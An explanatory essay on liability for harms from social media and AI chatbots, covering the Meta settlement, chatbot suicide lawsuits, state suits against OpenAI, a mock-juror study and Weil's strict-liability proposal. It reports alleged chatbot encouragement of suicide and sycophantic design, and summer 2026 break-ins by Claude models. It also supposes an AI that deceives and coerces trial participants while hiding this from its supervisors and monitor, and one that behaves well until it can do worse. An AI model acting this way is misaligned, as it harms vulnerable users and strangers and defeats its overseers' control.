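Dozens of other states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of encouraging excessive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case before trial, because the two sides still disputed the facts about deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of under-age users. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland in August. Meta settled less than ten days later, on 26 August, without admitting wrongdoing.

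JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, write that only $12 billion of the main sum is guaranteed. Roughly $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to equivalent restrictions and comparable payments through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. If they do, Meta would also tighten its own limits on teenagers.

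It can make sense for a company to pay more when its rivals behave better. A limit on Instagram does little for a teenager who spends the evening on TikTok instead, and it costs Meta more if its rivals don't have one.

Most of the duties concern features. The list below gives the main duties and, in the right-hand column, the kind of evidence that would show compliance.

| What Meta must do for teenagers | What would show compliance |
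|---|---|
| Limit use of Facebook and Instagram to two hours a day combined | Accounts lock after two hours |
| Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Accounts lock at midnight |
| Restrict notifications at night and during school | Logs of the notifications Meta sent |
| Hide like counts by default | The default setting |
| Offer a feed that isn't personalised | The option exists |
| Remove filters that imitate cosmetic procedures | The filters are gone |
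| Tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart within a year | The error rate of the age checks |

Meta could follow every rule in the table without teenagers sleeping better or feeling happier, and teenage depression could fall for unrelated reasons even if Meta didn't comply.

The age checks are the main exception to the focus on features, because the settlement sets accuracy thresholds for them. A threshold's effect depends on which errors it counts. If a platform had 90 million adult users and 10 million teenagers, a check that labelled everyone an adult would be 90% accurate and protect nobody. A check that was 95% accurate for each group would find 9.5 million teenagers, miss 500,000, and impose teenage limits on 4.5 million adults. Even a perfect check would show only that Meta knew which users were teenagers.

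An independent auditor, whom both Meta and a committee of up to six state attorneys general must approve, will check compliance. The auditor can interview staff, take concerns directly to the committee, and examine raw data, internal documents and systems. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations don't bind the company. The courts can enforce or modify the settlement. The full audit reports are confidential, and the public will see only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents therefore won't be able to judge the platforms' safety for themselves.

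Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, wants the company to have "effectiveness obligations", which would require its changes to produce substantially better results than its past efforts. He also insists that somebody other than Meta measure the harm young people experience. For example, a court could order Meta to halve the share of teenagers who report unwanted sexual advances in an independent survey, and let the company decide how.

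Others value the design changes themselves. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, expects quieter notifications and hidden like counts to reduce compulsive use and constant comparison with others. A duty to change a feature can also take effect quickly, and a judge can easily tell whether Meta has obeyed it. If Meta instead had a duty to reduce anxiety, it could blame exams, families or other apps whenever it failed.

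That objection is strong for general wellbeing but weak for harms that happen on the platform itself. If a stranger sends a 14-year-old a sexual message on Instagram, nobody needs a study to show where it happened. Béjar's proposal therefore seems most practical for unwanted contact and least practical for depression.

Some evidence also suggests that changing features isn't enough. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted some safety tools and that fewer than 1% of young US users were under parental supervision. European users have been able to choose a chronological feed for years, with no measurable evidence that it made young people happier. Under the settlement, Meta must remind teenagers of that option four times a year but can leave the personalised feed on by default.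 The institute expects more from the time limits, which apply by default. It still thinks the settlement should be judged by whether harm falls. The auditor will set or approve the metrics, and so could move the assessment some way towards this.

The settlement leaves individuals and schools free to sue, and it expressly doesn't set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. It could still help other plaintiffs, because once Instagram runs with a two-hour limit, a rival will find it harder to argue that such a limit is impractical.

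### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The chatbot cases began with the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. She brought a strict liability claim over the app's design and a negligence claim over the company's lack of care towards children.

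Character.AI argued that its app was software and therefore not a product. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge rejected that argument and let the design claim continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

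At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. So the judge didn't decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Her ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

The line she drew resembles the one in the K.G.M. case, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot because the words come from a model that the company trained, whereas Instagram's users write the posts. If a model encourages suicide because its training rewarded agreement, a plaintiff can call this a defect in the training, and the company can reply that the plaintiff is objecting to the words. The judge gave plaintiffs some help by writing that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". On that view, a bad design can injure someone through a conversation.

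Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the question. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, they also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

### Raine and the coordinated cases against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Adam had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he killed himself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, so the case rests on ChatGPT's design and the care the defendants took. The complaint also proposes a safer design, alleging that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for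 conversations about self-harm.

If that is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that it had no way to interrupt a conversation, though it can argue that a filter for despair would raise more false alarms because despair is harder to recognise than a request for song lyrics.

OpenAI replied that the injuries resulted from Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The company pointed to its terms of use, which bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid using it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Gizmodo.

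Edelson's argument is stronger on foreseeability, because a company that forbids something in its terms has evidently thought of it. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.15%, discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The disclosure came after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew while he was using the product, but it will make the same defence harder to sustain in cases about later deaths. The terms may still help OpenAI argue that Adam was partly at fault.

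OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's summary, describes OpenAI's evidence that he had earlier risk factors and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. A jury could treat those referrals as a sign that OpenAI took care, or it could conclude that the system had detected the danger each time and that OpenAI had designed it to continue the conversation.

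Similar suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that they concern GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. Coordination puts the cases before one court for the preliminary stages without deciding who is right. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI gave the model a sycophantic design, rushed it to market without adequate safety testing, and left out safety features. These are again claims about design and care, and the harm in each case is a person's injury.

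By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for suicide methods might have passed all of this as a discussion of Aristotle, so the family may need to propose a different safeguard. According to KQED, the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

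The outcome of a suit against a chatbot developer can depend on which harm the plaintiff alleges. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after using ChatGPT. A suit in state court concerns whether the chatbot contributed to her death, and a suit by his estate in federal court concerns whether it contributed to his. OpenAI tried to have the federal case paused, but its request failed in April 2026. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue. The conversations may be largely the same in both suits, but a jury could find that OpenAI should have foreseen one kind of death and not the other.

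### Victims who never used the chatbot

Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI had already raised defences about foreseeability and the duty to warn, and it added two more in October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denies liability for the criminal use of factual information and denies that ChatGPT is a product.

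The claim about factual information seems right for a question that thousands of people ask for innocent reasons, such as when a building is busiest. A library that lent the gunman a map wouldn't be liable. The claim is less convincing if, as one plaintiff alleges, ChatGPT encouraged the attack, because encouragement isn't information. If the court accepted the claim that ChatGPT is not a product, that would defeat strict liability but wouldn't by itself defeat a negligence claim.

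*OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that seven families sued OpenAI over the shooting. They allege that the company decided not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations, and that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous. If OpenAI's staff discussed whether to call the police, the company can hardly say that the danger was unimaginable. The dispute would then be about whether it had a duty to act and whether its decision was reasonable, which are questions of knowledge and care. The company could argue that many violent conversations lead to nothing and that reporting innocent people harms them.

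A court can also act before an injury occurs. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that she was in immediate danger. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. The judge based the order on the harm that might follow, and didn't have to decide whether the chatbot was defective.

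### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits, which share lawyers and long passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Florida's suit raises similar concerns, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims at the same time.

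In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite ChatGPT's age rating of 12+ or 13+, and they say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also allege that whistleblowers had warned of the dangers, that OpenAI kept releasing models without enough testing, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

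These suits resemble New Mexico's case against Meta. They depend mainly on what OpenAI told people and what it knew, with careless testing and manipulative design as supporting evidence. The states list many injuries, including suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and costly tax advice, but use them to show that OpenAI's safety claims were false.

That makes measured outcomes more relevant than they first appear. Carmakers can call a car safe even though cars sometimes hurt people, so whether ChatGPT is safe in the ordinary sense depends partly on how often it harms people and how often it helps them. A list of terrible incidents doesn't show either rate. OpenAI could try to defend itself with figures showing that such incidents are rare. The states could reply that parents would want to know about even a small risk of suicide, or that OpenAI made its claims before it had any such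 figures. A court could accept the second argument without deciding how dangerous ChatGPT is.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Few juries have decided cases about generative AI, but the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of how jurors might divide the blame. The researchers recruited 199 mock jurors online and taught them to look for causation, foreseeability and lack of care. Each juror then read two of four short stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

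Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. They blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 usable answers. They did so more often when the researchers had made the company part of the chain of causes. Nearly 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript blamed the AI, compared with about 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. A tendency to see AI as having a mind explained little of the difference between participants.

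The researchers then removed the AI from the list. For the manuscript, three participants had each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's share to the company. Another spread it across the other three parties roughly in proportion, which left the victim with 12%. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted their share of the fault, the third participant's change would reduce the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

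Nguyen and colleagues report two figures for how often the company escaped blame in this way. If the company should have absorbed all of the AI's share, it escaped some of that share in 71 of 97 answers (73%). If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, blame shifted away from the company in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because the higher one includes jurors who only scaled up their first answer. Even the lower figure may include people who changed their minds for other reasons, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

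In the last stage, the researchers explained how shares of fault affect damages. Under some state rules, a small change in these shares makes a large difference to the payment. For example, a victim who is 50% at fault may recover nothing, while one who is 49% at fault recovers about half. Jurors who learned of such a rule crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who hadn't. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, though together they moved final answers 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which it would have to pay everyone's share of the damages, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story contained no such promise.

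Unlike real jurors, these participants did not hear weeks of evidence or argue with one another. The stories also involved no deaths or children, so the results may not apply to a case like Raine.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount owed from whichever of them had money. This would help when jurors blame a user who can't pay, but not when they shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim alone, as happened in 23 answers.

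## Liability for harm without fault

If a demolition company's explosives throw a rock through a neighbour's roof, the company has to pay, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law has a gap when nobody knows how to prevent a danger, and he wants the law to treat the most advanced AI systems like explosives.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

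The rule comes in large part from an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Water from John Rylands's new reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. The House of Lords made Rylands pay although he wasn't at fault.

The modern American version is section 20 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm, which Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces in its teaching materials. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Strict liability covers only harm that comes from the danger that makes the activity abnormal, so if a demolition company's lorry hits a cyclist, ordinary negligence law applies.

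Courts use the rule sparingly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), which Illinois Courts cite in their notes on jury instructions, a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a Chicago suburb. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's maker strictly liable, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Other claims fail because the activity is too common. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) lists dams, crop irrigation and firework displays among the activities courts have called common. Shavell thinks the law should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, since a dangerous activity does more harm when more people engage in it. He found no country outside the United States that imposes this requirement.

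### Shavell's model of care and activity

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, also developed the main economic argument for strict liability. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out in algebra. Suppose a company spends x per user on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The cost to society per user is

x + p(x)h

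The total cost of care and harm is lowest when the company spends x\* on care. Under strict liability the company pays for both, so it chooses x\*. Under negligence, a well-informed court sets x\* as the standard of care, and a company that meets the standard pays only x\*. Spending less would raise its total cost because it would also have to pay for the harm, and spending more would gain it nothing. The company therefore takes the same care under both rules.

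The rules differ in how much of the activity they allow. Let z be the number of users and b(z) the benefit from serving them, before the costs of care and accidents. Society's net gain is

b(z) − z(x\* + p(x\*)h)

Under strict liability, the company's profit follows the same formula, so the company stops adding users when the next one would bring less benefit than x\* + p(x\*)h. Under negligence, it doesn't pay for the accidents that remain after reasonable care, so it keeps adding users until the next one's benefit falls to x\*. The more harm remains after reasonable care, the further the company goes past the stopping point under strict liability.

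For example, a product might yield $10 of benefit per user each year after the costs of production and care, but still do $12 of harm to other people despite all reasonable care. Under negligence, the company would owe nothing and sell the product, and society would lose $2 per user each year, or $20 million with 10 million users. Under strict liability, the company would owe $12 for every $10 of benefit, so it would withdraw the product. If the harm were $8, the company would sell the product under either rule, but would compensate the victims only under strict liability.

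The example depends on the victims being other people, because Shavell's model assumes that the company and its victims are strangers. If users knew they would suffer the $12 of harm themselves, they wouldn't want the product. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, therefore particularly emphasizes harm to outsiders. Chatbot users can in theory switch to a competitor, but a lonely 14-year-old is unlikely to estimate the risk correctly.

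Ramakrishnan would let a negligence court reach the same result by asking whether the company should have sold the product at all, but Weil thinks courts seldom ask such questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts can't easily judge. Shavell's example is a construction firm that replaces an old crane even though an injured person would have struggled to prove that the firm needed a new one. An AI developer might similarly spend another month investigating a model's odd behaviour.

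Lawsuits are expensive under either rule. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive. Strict liability should produce more claims but simpler ones, and he finds no clear reason to expect either rule to be cheaper overall. AI cases might not become much simpler, because plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, sometimes with statistical evidence.

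### The insolvency problem

Shavell's result assumes the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its expected payment is $50 million, or half a percent of the expected harm. It would reject a $60 million safeguard that eliminated the risk. If the possible harm doubled to $20 trillion, the developer's expected payment wouldn't change.

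Larger companies have more to lose, but not nearly enough. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the developer in the example had another $81 billion, its expected payment would rise to $131 million. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Insurance can also fall short for much smaller sums, as when the company's policies didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

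### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. It combines strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with a new kind of punitive damages. Courts would award these damages after a near miss, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster too large to insure.

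He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of their compensation.

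The proposal depends on several premises, including that advanced AI meets the test for an abnormally dangerous activity. The condition about reasonable care favours Weil, since developers can't reliably predict what a model will do after training. It's harder to say whether the activity is common. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but hundreds of millions of people use them. Under the Restatement, a court can call even a single company's activity common if it is pervasive in the community, as a gas company's pipes are.

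The risk must also be highly significant. A plaintiff could cite Anthropic's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is better evidence that the danger was foreseeable than that it was large. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon fits the test much better than the warm chatbot, whose risk to each user was tiny. A legislature could avoid this argument by naming the systems it wants to cover.

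Another premise is that courts can award such large punitive damages. At present a plaintiff usually has to show malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this requirement, and legislation could do so, but it couldn't override the Constitution's limits on punitive damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would satisfy the Constitution. It had upheld a much higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it.

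Even if the awards were lawful, they would be hard to calculate. If one expert puts the risk at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, their estimates imply awards of $2 billion and $20 million. Weil admits this is a formidable problem but points out that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed.

His example also leaves out the chance that no near miss occurs. If only one in ten such deployments led to a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the risk.

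The plan therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. The developer worth $50 billion would owe $10 billion for each near miss, which it could pay. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would owe $1 trillion each time. Covering the whole risk without bankrupting the developer would require at least 200 near misses per catastrophe.

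Nobody knows the real ratio. The break-ins by Claude models in the summer of 2026 suggest that some dangerous tendencies appear in smaller incidents first. But a system that understood its situation might behave well until it had the chance to do something much worse. Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this in the comments under his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He says the damages should depend heavily on whether the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, but a jury would find that difficult to decide.

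### Benefits that developers can't charge for

Ramakrishnan's point about people who benefit without paying also applies to the product that does $12 of harm and brings its users $10 of benefit. If it also brings $5 of benefit to people who don't pay for it, it makes society $3 better off, but strict liability would still drive it off the market.

Weil would keep the liability and subsidise the benefit. In this example, a $5 subsidy would bring the product back without giving companies a reason to tolerate harm they could prevent. But a government has to measure the benefit and find the money, and a court that imposes strict liability can't order the legislature to do either. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies.

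Dean Ball fears that liability would halt the software industry's dynamism. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists other activities that have received liability waivers, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, companies will still have strong reasons to build it after paying for the harm. This argument is convincing for products that companies can sell for most of their value, but less so for those they give away.

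### Deliberate misuse and shared responsibility

A developer might follow every standard safety practice and still release a model that a criminal can trick into running a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to work. Under strict liability, it might have to pay damages.

Ball objects with an analogy in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*. A man discovers a spring whose water gives less intelligent humans full human intelligence, then fences it off and sells the water. Ball thinks the man obviously shouldn't be liable for everything everyone does with human intelligence from then on.

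That is a good argument against unlimited liability, but section 20 covers only the harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. A terrorist who learns a missing step in making a pathogen from a chatbot is exploiting an abnormal danger, but a fraudster who uses one to correct his spelling is not. A court could ask how much harder the crime would have been without the model. Developers can also build safeguards, whereas the man in the analogy can't change what the water does. Weil makes a similar point about guns, which nobody knows how to make usable for home defence but not for murder.

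There is some precedent for strict liability when a third party commits a crime. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves had blown up an explosives storage site in Alaska to hide their theft. The state's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for the damage to nearby property. A court could reason the same way about a model that criminals had stolen. But a developer that has to pay for every misuse will also make its models refuse more legitimate requests. Those extra refusals may be justified if they prevent a pandemic, but they are harder to justify if they only keep fraudsters from getting help with spelling.

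Often the user, the developer and a company that adapted the model have all contributed to the harm. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to deal with such cases. The injured person, who must not be a user of the system, would have to show that the system did something that would be a tort if a human did it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor the company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen this. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been.

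The bill's rule is narrower than the rule for tigers, because it applies only when the system has behaved wrongfully by human standards. If an AI system gave mistaken advice that a careful doctor would also have given, the developer wouldn't be liable for negligence under the bill. But the bill would cover an agent like Ramakrishnan's, which defrauds a stranger to keep its user's business profitable.

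Joint liability for all the contributors would do little about catastrophes. Five companies worth $50 billion each could pay $250 billion between them, or 2.5% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

### Open-weight models and small developers

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them later, and other people can remove the safeguards. Weil thinks the developer could plausibly be liable if someone used a modified version to do harm. A developer that earns nothing from most of its users would feel this threat especially strongly and might stop publishing weights. Researchers and small companies that depend on free models would then lose them.

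Some of the risk from open models is also too indirect for any lawsuit. If publishing an open model helps rivals catch up, a leading company may rush out its next model, and that model may injure someone. The injured person couldn't plausibly sue the company that published the open model. Weil therefore suggests that governments may need to regulate open models directly.

Small developers have a different complaint. AI Frontiers argues that large companies can afford staff to follow dozens of state laws, but small ones can't. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, published by the investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in the question, also warns against stifling competition. Weil replies that strict liability has no compliance rules to follow, so a company has the same incentive in every state to make its system safe enough to justify what it might owe.

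A small company has less to lose under strict liability, because it can't pay more than it is worth. A start-up worth $10 million that imposed a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe would expect to pay only $10,000. Strict liability alone could therefore encourage developers to move their most dangerous projects to small companies. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but it would probably also force some small companies out of the market.

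### Whether insurers can price the risk

Weil wants insurers involved partly because AI companies' managers may be too optimistic. Insurers would in effect become a licensing authority, since a developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead.

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July 2026 that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed government measures to build a stronger AI insurance market. If no insurer will offer cover, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on any company that can't raise the money itself.

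Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for accidents. Insurers try to prevent this by monitoring their customers, leaving them to pay part of each loss and refusing cover to the careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects such efforts to work best for catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders, where market pressure is weak. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, ideally from a specialised mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also favours a mutual and expects it to enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

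A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' carelessness, but it couldn't insure the whole loss. If the developer worth $50 billion bought $500 billion of cover, a fair premium for the 1 in 1,000 risk would be $500 million. Adding its own expected loss of $50 million, the developer would bear $550 million of the $10 billion total expected loss. That is 11 times what it would bear without insurance, but less than 6% of the total.

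### Irreversible harm

After a chatbot contributes to a death, a court cannot undo it, but it can compensate the family and order changes that protect other users. A catastrophe might leave no functioning court, or nobody to sue. Until one happens, a system's record is very weak evidence about the danger, because a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe will have a clean record 999 times out of 1,000.

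The threat of liability can influence a developer in advance, but only up to the amount the developer and its insurers can pay. Near-miss damages can extend that threat only if there are enough near misses. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. For harm beyond what the developer and its insurers can pay, somebody has to judge the system beforehand, from its design, its safeguards and its behaviour in tests.

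Anthropic's public position has moved in this direction. In 2024, according to Weil, the company told California lawmakers that it preferred deterrence to pre-harm enforcement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation. Ortutay reports that these include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Amodei would also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A large company might find such rules easier to meet than its smaller rivals, but that doesn't make the argument for them wrong.

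Weil warns that regulators would have to estimate the danger before any failure they could learn from, whereas a jury would estimate it afterward. Some of their rules would probably be too strict and others too lax. But a regulator can refuse permission to release a model while the danger remains uncertain. If the refusal proves unnecessary, the developer can release the model later, although people could die because of the delay if the model would have helped doctors treat a disease.

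## Judging a system by its rate of harm

A clean record can be very good evidence about harms that happen hundreds of times a year, though it is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. Anyone using the record has to decide what to count and what to compare it with.

### Events, exposure, period and comparison group

A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of exposure over a stated period. The exposure can be people, hours of use or miles driven. To find the excess harm, a regulator also needs the rate among similar people who did not use the system.

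In the invented example of the warm chatbot, the events are serious acts of self-harm, the exposure is 10 million users and the period is a year. There were 1,150 events, or 11.5 per 100,000 users. Without the update there would have been about 1,000, or 10 per 100,000, so the excess is 1.5 per 100,000.

The same change can raise or lower the rate of harm depending on how exposure is measured. Suppose the warmer chatbot kept people talking for 20% longer. If self-harm per user rose by 15%, self-harm per hour of conversation would have fallen by about 4%, and the company could truthfully publish the second figure. The rate per user is the better measure here because the update caused the extra hours.

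The count would also vary from year to year even if nothing changed. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number, or about 32 when 1,000 events are expected. Most years would therefore have between 940 and 1,060 events. An excess of 150 is nearly five standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large in only a few years out of a million.

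A mistake in the baseline is a more serious worry than chance. If the update attracted lonelier users, so that the expected number was 1,100, the excess falls from 150 to 50, which could plausibly be chance. A company accused of causing the 150 extra events would be wise to focus its defense on disputing the baseline of 1,000.

### Why none of the victims could prove causation

If the baseline withstands that challenge, there is a 13% chance (150/1,150) that the update harmed any given victim about whom we know nothing else. Civil courts require more than 50%, so all 1,150 victims would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 150 injuries it certainly caused.

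The general formula uses the relative risk (RR), which is the rate among users divided by the rate without the system:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

This exceeds 50% only when RR is above 2. The chatbot would have to more than double the number of events, to over 2,000, before an ordinary victim could win on the statistics alone. Courts have applied the same arithmetic to medicines. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Ninth Circuit held that they needed statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, and their evidence did not show this.

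The 13% is an average, and better evidence can change the estimate for a particular person. Suppose that people who used the chatbot for more than three hours a day accounted for 180 of the events, 80 of which would probably have happened without the update. The chance that the update caused any one of these events is 100/180, or 56%, so all 180 victims could win full compensation. For the other 970 victims, 50 of whom were harmed by the update, the chance would be 5%, and they would get nothing. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged the user could raise one person's chance much further.

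The formula also assumes that the update prevented no self-harm. If it led 250 people to harm themselves and stopped 100 others, the chance that it caused a given victim's self-harm would be 22%, but no one could tell this from the count, which would still be 1,150.

### Paying for harm that nobody can trace

A court could make the company pay each victim in proportion to the probability that it caused that victim's injury. If each event costs $2 million, the 1,150 victims would receive about $261,000 each. The company would pay $300 million in total, the cost of the 150 extra events, so it would have the right incentive to prevent them.

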